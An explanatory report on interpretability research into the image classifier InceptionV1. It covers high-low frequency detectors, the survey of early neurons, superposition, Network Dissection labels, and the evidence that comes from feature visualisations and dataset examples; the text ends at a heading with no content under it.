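# High-low frequency detectors and other features nobody expected to find in InceptionV1

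## What was found, and what a reader needs to know first

High-low frequency detectors are a group of fifteen artificial neurons in InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Each responds strongly when one side of a small patch of the image holds fine detail and the other side is smooth or varies only coarsely. A typical case is the metal mesh of a microphone in front of a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found the fifteen among the 256 neurons of mixed3a, one of the network's early layers, and wrote that they would not have expected to find such neurons there.

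These neurons have drawn attention because the researchers who found them did not expect them. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and a standing doubt about it is that researchers may find only what they already have in mind. Here they reported a feature they had not had in mind. A feature is a property of the input to which a neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons, responds. To judge how much this matters, a reader needs to know what a neuron in such a network is and what "frequency" means for a picture.

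### The network

InceptionV1 is also called GoogLeNet, the name under which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered it in the 2014 ImageNet challenge (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014). Programs in the contest assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. GoogLeNet won with an error rate of 6.67%, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among its five best guesses. The team got that figure by averaging the scores of seven networks over 144 croppings of each picture. One network with one cropping had an error rate of 10.07%, and the interpretability researchers studied a single network of this kind.

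The network takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and computes a score for each category through a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by running the network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each label gives only the category of the picture, so any detector for edges, textures or blurred backgrounds inside the network is a by-product of learning to sort photographs.

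### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The replacement of negative totals by zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The result $a$ is the neuron's response, or activation.

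A neuron that takes the brightness of three pixels in a row as input, with weights −1, 0 and +1 and no constant, is a crude edge detector. On the values 10, 10, 90 (dark on the left, bright on the right) the total is 80, and the neuron responds. On 90, 10, 10 the total is −80, which the ReLU turns into zero, and on three equal values the total is already zero. The neuron therefore detects only edges that are bright on the right. Detecting the opposite edge, or a horizontal one, requires more neurons with the same weights mirrored or turned. Researchers call a set of neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing a neuron family. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors are a neuron family whose members differ in orientation.

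An edge can occur anywhere in a picture, so the network slides a small window across the image and applies the same weights at each position. This operation is called a convolution. It produces a grid of responses, one for each position, that maps where the pattern occurs. In this report, "neuron" means the whole detector with its one set of weights, which engineers would call a channel. Each neuron is named by its layer and a number, as in mixed3a 136.

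Each of the 64 neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, combines 147 numbers from a window of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Each later layer takes as its input the response maps from the layer before. A neuron in the third layer, conv2d2, covers a window of 3 by 3 positions in 64 such maps, so it has 576 weights, nine for each neuron of the previous layer. If a network can be understood at all, it is through these small squares of weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains that a positive weight means that activity of the earlier neuron at that position excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

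From mixed3a onwards, each layer runs four branches in parallel on the same input, with windows of different sizes, and stacks their outputs. In mixed3a the branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons, for a total of 256. The high-low frequency detectors get their input in two steps. A 1 by 1 convolution first condenses the 192 maps of conv2d2 into a smaller number, and a 3 by 3 convolution then combines those.

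Stacking layers widens the view. The part of the image that can affect a neuron's response at one position is its receptive field, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in pixels:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in step $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions the window moves at a time in step $i$. Some steps are pooling steps, which keep only the largest response in each neighbourhood and so shrink the grid. With the window sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the sum for a high-low frequency detector is 1 + 6 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 16, or 43 pixels, about a fifth of the picture's width. The outermost pixels usually have little influence. The same arithmetic gives the last column below. The widest fields in mixed3a and mixed3b belong to the branches with 5 by 5 windows.

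| Layer | Neurons | Grid of positions | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | 91 |

At each of 784 overlapping positions in a photograph, a high-low frequency detector therefore receives input only from a patch the size of a small icon, not from the whole object.

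### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness varies from place to place. For regular stripes, it is one divided by the distance after which the pattern repeats. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels have a quarter of that frequency, 0.0625 cycles per pixel.

If the fine stripes fill the left half of a 43-pixel patch and the coarse ones fill the right half, the fine pattern repeats about five times. The coarse pattern completes little more than one cycle, so it looks like a soft change from light to dark. At this scale, "low frequency" therefore covers most of what people would ordinarily call smooth, blurred or plain.

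One can describe any patch of a photograph as a mixture of waves of many frequencies, even if it has no regular stripes. Fur, lettering and wire mesh have much more energy in the high frequencies than clear sky does. Putting a lens out of focus removes high frequencies and leaves low ones, so when a sharp subject stands in front of a blurred background, there are high frequencies on one side of the subject's edge and mostly low frequencies on the other.

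This contrast differs from an ordinary edge, which the three-pixel detector above finds by comparing brightness on two sides. Where fine black and white stripes meet plain mid-grey, the average brightness is the same on both sides, but the frequency changes abruptly. It also matters which side has the fine detail. A detector that responds to fine detail on the left and smoothness on the right has the opposite polarity to its mirror image.

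Olah and colleagues suggest that such a detector is one of several cues the network uses to find the boundaries of objects, especially where the background is out of focus.

### The Circuits thread

The Clarity team at OpenAI discovered the high-low frequency detectors. Chris Olah and colleagues described them briefly in *Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay, and Ludwig Schubert and colleagues devoted an article to them in January 2021. According to that article's statement of contributions, Olah first noted the neurons as worth pursuing while surveying the early layers, and Schubert and Chelsea Voss ran the experiments and wrote the text.

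Both pieces appeared in the Circuits thread of Distill, an online machine learning journal. The Circuits researchers proposed to go through one network neuron by neuron and work out what each responds to and how it connects to the rest, whereas most interpretability work tries to give a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. InceptionV1 was six years old by then, but with around 10,000 neurons it was small enough for a group to attempt this.

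*Zoom In* set out three claims for the project to test. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and can be studied rigorously. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with three that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the other was badly wrong.

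Other researchers did not generally accept even the claim about features. Some thought it nearly self-evident that networks contain neurons with a recognisable meaning. Others held that image classifiers rely mostly on texture and on patterns people cannot perceive, and that earlier papers had misread the supposedly meaningful neurons. Olah and colleagues reported that they had become convinced, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, that the typical neuron is understandable. They also conceded that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

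The thread was also an experiment in publishing. It collected nine short articles, along with comments from outside experts. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021), for instance, includes a response by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists from the University of Edinburgh. Earlier authors in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Distill told readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research. Most journals screen articles more strictly, so the case for the detectors rests on the evidence in the articles, with little support from the fact that they were published.

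### What the researchers expected, and what they claimed

The team expected to find some features. Edge detectors were one example, since the first layer of an image network trained on photographs was well known to learn filters for edges at various angles. Curve detectors were also unsurprising, for several reasons that Schubert and colleagues give. Neuroscientists had already reported them in the visual cortex of animals (the article cites 2019 work by Jiang, Li and Tang on groups of neurons in macaque monkeys that encode curvature). It is also easy to imagine how a network would build a curve from short edges, and curves are obviously useful for recognising objects.

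Olah and colleagues, however, did not expect to find high-low frequency detectors. They wrote that the neurons confused them at first but looked simple and elegant in retrospect. Whether people in other fields would have been equally surprised is discussed later, with the argument from surprise.

The articles base two claims on the discovery. The one in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* responds to the worry that researchers who study a network one neuron at a time may understand only the features they already find intuitive, and not the rest of the network. Schubert and colleagues reply that the fifteen neurons show that "it's possible to understand at least somewhat unintuitive features". *Zoom In* had made much the same point ten months earlier, as a question and a statement of belief.

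The other claim is more ambitious, and Olah and colleagues make it more cautiously, in a parenthesis. They write that some researchers hope people who understand a model will learn from it "better abstractions for thinking about the world". They offer the detectors as "perhaps, an example of a small success", because the team had found a natural and useful visual feature without anticipating it.

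Both claims require the description of the neurons to be correct. Schubert and colleagues' claim also requires the feature to be one that people would not readily guess, while Olah and colleagues' claim requires it to give people a way of thinking about images that they lacked before.

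## The survey of every early neuron and the unexpected features it turned up

The high-low frequency detectors came out of a survey. Olah had set out to think at least briefly about every neuron in InceptionV1, and in 2020 he and the Clarity team published a catalogue of the first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, which contain 1,056 neurons, or about a tenth of the network. Studying later layers neuron by neuron led the team to other features they found surprising, or at least worth singling out. These features give a fair idea of what the method finds and how much evidence usually supported a label.

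### How the team sorted the neurons

The team started with the early layers because they contain few neurons and lie close to the input, so each circuit is only a few layers deep. For each neuron, the researchers looked at feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and dataset examples, which are natural images (or crops of them) that excite it. They also looked at how the weights build the neuron from the previous layer and how the next layer uses it. Then they sorted the neurons into families by hand.

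The team studied a few neurons for months and gave them an article of their own, but spent only a few minutes on many others. It suspected that some families were real groupings, but called many others "categories of convenience" or had little confidence in them. It also left open whether the whole scheme reflects clusters in the network or is just a useful arrangement for people. To defend the scheme, the team noted that Mendeleev is said to have found the periodic table by shuffling cards with the elements on them, and that biologists classified species long before they had a theory of evolution. These examples are a good argument for sorting things early, but they don't show that any particular family is real, since naturalists also once classified whales as fish.

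Readers can check part of the work in the online catalogue, where clicking on a neuron shows the 50 neurons in the previous layer and the 50 in the next layer that it connects to most strongly. The team offered this as a guard against cherry-picking.

The families become more varied from layer to layer. Most neurons in conv2d0 detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge at one angle. In conv2d1, some edge detectors respond regardless of which side of the edge is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 detect lines, and a handful respond to different textures on the two sides of their receptive field. The high-low frequency detectors appear in mixed3a, along with detectors for curves, small circles and triangles. By mixed3b there are detectors for spirals and object boundaries, and crude detectors for very small heads. Four larger-scale high-low frequency detectors turned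 up in the next layer, mixed4a.

In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. If coverage means the share of neurons, the team understood all but around 210 of the early neurons and only about a quarter of the later ones. The team could not categorise the neuron conv2d1 44. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later split it into several parts, including brightness gradients at various angles and colour contrasts, using a sparse autoencoder (a small second network that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of a larger set of features).

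### Missing colour and parted fur

Before mixed3a, the colour detectors respond to a change from one colour to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow. In mixed3a the team found neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into such a neuron are negative, and they come from colour detectors. The team summarised the calculation as roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). Written out as a formula, it is

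$$a = \max(0,\; b - v_1c_1 - v_2c_2 - \dots)$$

where $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the responses of the colour detectors and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are positive numbers. Since responses are never negative, colour can only lower the total. The excitation has to come from the constant $b$ or from small positive weights elsewhere. Suppose $b$ is 1 and every $v$ is 2. On a grey patch all the colour detectors are at zero, so the response is 1. As soon as any one of them reaches 0.5, the total drops to zero and the neuron falls silent. The team suggested that such neurons help to pick out black-and-white photographs, which may be commoner in some ImageNet categories than in others.

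This is one of the better-supported labels in the survey because the weights are so simple. Statistical evidence also suggests that the neurons belong together. *Branch Specialization* reports that all nine detectors of black-and-white versus colour in mixed3a are in the branch with 5 by 5 windows, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If such neurons were scattered at random, the chance of this would be below 1 in 100 million. The article notes that this branch also has larger windows than its neighbours, and that window size alone might explain the clustering. However, the corresponding branch of mixed3b contains curve detectors and no colour detectors. Either way, the nine neurons have something real in common, provided that the team sorted them without regard to their branch. The clustering cannot show that this shared property is the absence of colour.

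There is less evidence for the fur detectors in mixed3b. They respond where fur parts, as hair does on a person's head. Neurons in mixed3a already respond to fur that lies in a particular direction, and a fur-parting detector combines them to respond to converging fur, with one slant on one side of the window and a different slant on the other. The team thought this circuit was probably specific to ImageNet, which contains many dogs.

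The evidence about the fur neurons comes from the routine inspection and a reading of their weights. None of the articles Distill lists in the thread is about fur. The weights make it plausible that the neurons respond to fine lines that slant towards a common seam, but feathers or combed grass might activate them too. Someone would have to test the neurons on such pictures to find out.

### Dog heads that face left and right

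A network trained on ImageNet has to tell about a hundred kinds of dog apart, so InceptionV1 predictably has many neurons for parts of dogs. But Olah and colleagues were surprised by how some of them fit together. They traced a circuit across four layers. Over three of these, one set of neurons deals with dog heads facing left and a mirrored set deals with heads facing right. At each step the two sets inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Finally, neurons with excitatory input from both sets respond to a head facing either way.

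The team calls this pattern "unioning over cases". The edge detectors in conv2d1 are a simple example. They add up one detector for an edge that is dark on the left and another for the same edge when it is dark on the right. In the dog circuit, the mutual inhibition adds something like an exclusive "or", because evidence for both directions at once partly cancels out.

The positions of the weights fit this account. Some intermediate neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights favour a head only on the correct side. In the merging step, the excitatory regions for the two directions extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can fall on the same point. A circuit that added up eyes, snout and fur anywhere in the window, ignoring their arrangement, would have been easier to learn. Olah and colleagues also found more direct connections that bypass the left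 and right pathways, so this account leaves out part of the circuit.

An intervention also supports the account. Olah reported that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This is stronger evidence than any number of example pictures because it tests a prediction. If the neuron merely responded to fur, removing it would have affected left-facing animals just as much. But the report is a single sentence in a talk. *Zoom In* promised an article that would examine the circuit in depth and test the theory by editing its weights, and the thread has no such article.

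Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) provided some outside support. While studying how the network's branches specialize, Bozoukov found features in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed a feature in mixed4c that responds to animal faces. Bozoukov traces such links by deleting the activity that best matches one feature and finding what changes most in the next layer. The short paper gives one worked circuit of this kind. It supports the idea that the network separates the two directions and then merges them, but it does not test whether they inhibit each other.

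### A car feature among the dog neurons

One neuron in mixed4c detects cars. Its weights favour car windows in the upper part of its input and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature across a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than keeping it in a car neuron as one might expect.

They call this superposition. The network spreads a feature over neurons that also carry other features, so a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. A later layer could still tell the features apart. Suppose, for example, that neuron A responds to terriers and cars, and neuron B to spaniels and cars, each with a response of 1. A terrier then excites only A, a spaniel only B, and a car both. A later neuron that computes $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ responds to cars alone, and one that computes $\max(0, A -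 B)$ responds to terriers alone, so two neurons can carry three features. This fails when a terrier and a spaniel appear in the same picture, because together they excite A and B just as a car does. Sharing therefore works best for things that seldom occur together, which is why Olah and colleagues think cars and dogs suit it. The possible gain is much larger in a layer with hundreds of neurons, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

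There is good evidence that this network contains polysemantic neurons. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, had already reported neurons in mixed4d that react to several unrelated concepts. It also reported neurons in mixed4e that react to more than one thing, such as ice cream and bread, but noted that these things usually look alike. Resemblance does not explain mixed4e 55, which responds to cats and cars. Its feature visualisations show parts of cats and parts of cars separately, with no feature that the two might share.

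The car circuit adds a clue about why such neurons form. The network had a neuron for cars alone and mixed cars with dogs one layer later, so confusion between the two cannot be the reason. Olah and colleagues believe the mixture saves neurons, but one circuit is weak evidence for that.

If they are right, superposition also limits the survey. In his talk, Olah asked whether there are hidden features that nobody sees because they are only small parts of many neurons. Inspecting neurons one at a time would miss them. Superposition would also make the weights harder to read, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

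### Labels from a fixed list

Three years before the survey, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had labelled neurons by a quite different method. They assembled a large set of pictures with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of these, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the thing. A program runs the pictures through a network and treats a neuron as "on" wherever its response is in its top 0.5%. It then compares the area where neuron $k$ is on, $M_k$, with the area that carries the label $c$, $L_c$, across all the relevant pictures:

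$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for any concept on which it scores above 0.04, and name it after the highest-scoring concept. In their illustration of the method, they make 1,197 such comparisons for a neuron.

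The threshold of 0.04 is low. A neuron that is on over 100,000 pixels and shares 10,000 of them with a concept that covers 160,000 scores 10,000 / 250,000, which is exactly 0.04, even though nine tenths of the area where it is on lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changes how many detectors a network has, but not how the networks rank against one another.

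A fixed procedure treats everything alike, so it allows comparisons that a person judging by eye could hardly make fairly. Bau and colleagues used this to test whether single neurons are special. They took the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and replaced its 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts that the method could match fell by 80%. This supports the survey's decision to look at neurons rather than at arbitrary combinations of them.

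For each neuron, the procedure picks the best match among the listed concepts, or none, so it cannot return a concept that nobody put on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching an understandable concept will score badly if their data has no label for it. High-low frequency detectors would have had little chance of being identified, because the 47 textures on the list have labels only for whole pictures and no label marks the line where fine texture gives way to a smooth area. The list also merges labels that differ only in position words such as "left" and "top". The procedure therefore could not have separated left-facing from right-facing dog heads, even if the pathways had scored well as "dog" or "head".

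A neuron that matches no listed concept might be a discovery, but the score can't be used to tell whether it is. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, reports that 110 of the 384 neurons in one middle layer match some concept at the 0.04 threshold. The other 274 could detect something unlisted, several unrelated things, or nothing that anyone could describe.

The automatic labels are also weakest in the early layers, where the survey found its high-low frequency detectors. Bau and colleagues studied neurons that earlier raters had found interpretable in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes. They showed people the image patches that most strongly activate each neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the first layer, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the labels that people had written. In the fifth layer, they accepted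 71% and 91%.

### Cat or whiskers

The Clarity team ran into this problem in mixed3b. Many neurons there looked like curve or boundary detectors, but the list matched them weakly with whole objects, which such an early layer was unlikely to detect. The best match for mixed3b 372 was "cat", but when the team inspected the neuron, it appeared to respond to left-pointing whiskers.

Both labels fit the pictures in a way, because whiskers in photographs are usually on cats, and the pixels where a whisker detector is active therefore tend to be labelled "cat". An overlap score cannot distinguish a whisker detector from a cat detector. The neuron more likely detects whiskers, because it receives input from a patch at most 91 pixels wide, which often leaves out most of the animal. But the team mentioned the case only in passing and chose its own label by eye. Testing the neuron on cats with hidden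 whiskers, whiskers that point right, or a fan of thin lines with no cat nearby would show which label is correct.

Labels assigned by a program or a person can also overstate how selective a neuron is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took neurons that Network Dissection describes as object detectors, some of them in GoogLeNet, and measured how well they separate pictures with the object from pictures without it. The neurons missed many pictures that contained the object and responded to many that did not. Gale and colleagues concluded that image classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines "detector", but the results are still a reason for caution about names such as "dog-head detector", because a neuron can respond strongly to dog heads and also to many other things.

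Inspecting pictures by eye is also risky, because anyone who looks at a dozen of them for long enough will find something they have in common, and the team published no threshold for leaving a neuron unlabelled. The researchers knew of this risk, and *Branch Specialization* concedes that in the later layers of AlexNet, where similar neurons seem to gather in dozens of small clusters, it is hard to be sure one "isn't just seeing patterns in noise". Gorton warns against looking only at the pictures that excite a feature most, and samples pictures from ten levels of response instead. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replace the human judge with an automatic score that agrees well with human ratings. Their score measures how interpretable a neuron is, but not whether a particular label is right.

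A survey can therefore establish that there are candidates worth studying and roughly how common they appear to be. The team put 15 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, about 6%, in the high-low frequency family, though that figure depends on where they drew the family's borders. The survey cannot establish that the label is correct, because the only evidence for the label is the pictures and weights that suggested it. A proper test needs pictures chosen because they could prove the label wrong. Researchers can also start from chosen pictures, as Entezari and Bair (2019) did when they tested a network's units for sensitivity to blur. They reported "blur-contrast boundary units", which sound much like high-low frequency detectors.

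## Evidence from images shown to the neurons

After the survey suggested that some neurons respond to a change in spatial frequency, Schubert and colleagues tested the idea with three sets of images. They used a program to generate images that excite each neuron as strongly as possible, searched the training photographs for those that do the same, and drew synthetic patterns whose angle and fineness they could set exactly. The generated images and photographs had already helped to produce the neurons' label. The synthetic patterns were a stricter test because the researchers could use the label to predict which pattern should excite which neuron.

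### Images built by optimisation

To make a feature visualisation, a program searches for the picture that gives the largest response $a(x)$, where $x$ stands for all the pixel values. It starts from random noise, works out for each pixel whether a higher value would raise or lower the response, and shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step in essentially this form:

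$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights while the pictures stay fixed.

For example, the derivatives of the three-pixel edge detector's response equal its weights, which are −1 for the left pixel, 0 for the middle one and +1 for the right one. If the program starts from the almost uniform values 50, 50, 51 with $\eta = 10$, the first step gives 40, 50, 61 and the second gives 30, 50, 71. The response rises from 1 to 21 to 41, and an edge appears that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The middle pixel stays at 50 because it doesn't affect the response.

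Schubert and colleagues argue that feature visualization shows what causes a neuron to respond. They reason that a pixel changes from the initial noise only because the change made the neuron respond more strongly, so any pattern that emerges must be a cause of the response. Photographs can't establish causes in this way, because something that excites a neuron may always appear together with something that does not.

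*Feature Visualization*, which Schubert and colleagues cite for the details of the method, reports that plain optimisation fills the image with meaningless fine noise to which the network responds strongly. Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which also discourages genuine fine detail. Others move the image about, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. For most of the images in the 2017 article, the program took 2,560 steps, and at each one it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, turned it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusted waves that run across the whole image, rather than individual pixels. These choices all influence the result, so we can't assume that every changed pixel reflects the neuron's preference.

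Noise of this kind is a particular worry for neurons whose supposed feature involves fine detail. But the noise, and the measures against it, should affect the left and right of an image in much the same way. In the visualisations of the high-low frequency detectors, one side is fine and the other coarse, and the line between them lies at a different angle for each neuron. Neither the noise nor the measures against it explain this pattern, so it very probably comes from the neurons.

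A single optimised image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. To look for others, the program can optimise a batch of images together and add a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. The version in *Feature Visualization* first computes a table $G$ for each image. If $a_i(x,y)$ is the response of neuron $i$ in some layer at position $(x,y)$, then

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

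An entry is large if neurons $i$ and $j$ tend to be active at the same places. The diversity term compares these tables for every pair of images $p$ and $q$:

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{G^p \cdot G^q}{\lVert G^p\rVert\,\lVert G^q\rVert}$$

Each fraction is 1 if the two tables have the same proportions and smaller if they differ. The program maximises $C$ together with the neuron's response. Because the sums run over all positions, the tables record which textures and colours an image contains, but mostly not where they are. Maximising $C$ therefore encourages varied content much more than varied layouts.

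The diversity term can correct a wrong first impression of what a neuron detects. A simple visualisation of mixed4a 143 shows two eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. The term can also reveal a second, unrelated stimulus, as it did for mixed4e 55, which responds to both cats and cars.

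Schubert and colleagues generated images for mixed3a 136 with a diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from each other, and every image still showed the contrast between fine and coarse. They were "reasonably confident" that any other preferred pattern would have shown up. Some extra patterns do form along the dividing line, but they think these probably lie outside the area that has much influence on the neuron. If so, the neuron's response didn't produce them. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details.

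However, a property that persists across the optimised images may not be part of what defines the feature. The optimised images for these detectors also show only greens and magentas on the fine side. Schubert and colleagues suspect that this comes from a slight bias towards those colours in the earlier neurons that detect fine detail. Someone who had only the optimised images could reasonably conclude that the detectors respond to green and magenta texture.

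### What a maximum leaves open

An optimised image shows one way to excite a neuron very strongly, but not what usually excites it or how it responds to less extreme images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the criticism that a feature that raises the response to only 70% of its maximum may go undetected.

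Knowing where a function is smallest and largest is not enough to tell whether its response in between is strong or weak. For example, between 0 and 1, the functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x^{10}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.8$, $f$ equals 0.8 and $g$ equals about 0.11.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this into a series of proofs about what a user can predict about a neuron's response to a new image, given its largest and smallest responses and the images that produce them. For neural networks in general, the user is not guaranteed to be able to tell even whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if the user knows that the function only ever rises, as $f$ and $g$ do. The guarantee does hold for some very simple functions, such as a straight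 line with one input. The proofs concern only what can be established from the extremes, and do not show that any particular neuron in InceptionV1 behaves strangely between them.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose neurons in the last layer, where each neuron is known to stand for one category. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network processes cats, it should excite roughly the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in each layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. It stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. An optimised image can therefore excite a neuron through different earlier neurons than photographs do.

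This result does not directly apply to the high-low frequency detectors. Only three layers come before mixed3a, so there are fewer possible alternative routes, and the test did not include neurons there. Geirhos and colleagues also modified networks so that their visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while the networks classified photographs almost as well as before. That matters to an auditor with reason to distrust a network's builder, but nobody has suggested that anyone tampered with InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to explore rather than confirm, and always together with other methods.

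Researchers still use the technique. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and still needs random transformations to keep out high-frequency artefacts. In neuroscience, *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) optimises images against models of the human visual system, and other groups have tried similar images on mice.

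*VITAL* (2025), one attempt to improve the images, reports better average scores than older methods for 90 neurons in the middle of networks. One score is the difference between a neuron's mean response to the synthetic images and to control images, and the other measures how well its response separates the two sets. Better scores mean that the synthetic images excite the intended neuron more reliably. The images still don't show what produces responses between the extremes, so the 2021 visualisations remain a good reason to suspect that the neurons detect frequency contrast but only weak evidence that they detect nothing else.

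### Photographs that excite the neurons

Dataset examples show whether a pattern from the optimiser also excites the neuron in real pictures. Schubert and colleagues searched ImageNet for the images that most excite mixed3a 136 and cropped each one around the point where the response peaks. Cropping matters for such an early neuron because a whole photograph contains hundreds of patches unrelated to the peak.

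Every crop has a finely patterned area next to a smoother one. Many show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the microphone's mesh, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. In others, the contrast is unrelated to focus, as with the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

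These pictures settle the question about colour, because neither microphone mesh nor brushed metal is usually green or magenta. They also show the neuron responding strongly where there is no boundary between objects. A watermark is not an object in the scene, and the metal and the screen belong to the same player. Schubert and colleagues conclude that high-low frequency detectors are not boundary detectors, although they often respond at boundaries. A few clear counterexamples are enough for this conclusion, even though the crops are an extreme selection.

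A display of the strongest crops cannot establish that the neuron responds to frequency contrast and little else. About 1.2 million training photographs, with 784 positions in each, give some 940 million patches, so a hundred crops would be roughly one patch in nine million. The neuron could respond moderately to something quite different in millions of other patches, and none of them would appear in the display. Olah and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit for the curve detectors, writing that even their full set of arguments could not exclude some rare secondary case in which the neurons respond to a different kind of stimulus.

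The same team had already used a better procedure in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020), which studied the curve detector mixed3b 379. This neuron responds in only about 11% of cases. Many of the images that excite it most strongly contain clocks, so someone who looked only at those might take it for a clock detector. The researchers therefore sampled images at random from each level of response, including levels where the neuron's value before the ReLU is negative. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images, without seeing the responses, into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves at a very different angle.

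The four groups separated well by level of response, and the strongest responses came reliably from curves. But strong responses are so rare that they hardly show on a plot of how often each level occurs. Most of the time the neuron is silent or barely active, and many of the images that excite it weakly had no curve that Cammarata had noticed. To judge how much this matters, the team weighted each level of response by its size, using

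$$E[a] = \sum_a a\,p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of cases with response $a$. By this measure, one response of 10 counts as much as a hundred responses of 0.1. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average response. The team put the remaining 45% down to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Labelling errors certainly played some part, because a closer look turned up faint curves in many of the images marked as having none.

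*High-Low Frequency Detectors* doesn't break down the average response of any of its fifteen neurons by what causes it. The neurons respond most strongly to frequency contrast, but the crops don't show whether that contrast accounts for 90% of their average response or 40%. Sampling images across activation levels, as Gorton later did for the same early layers, would be a first step towards finding out.

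### How well people read the images

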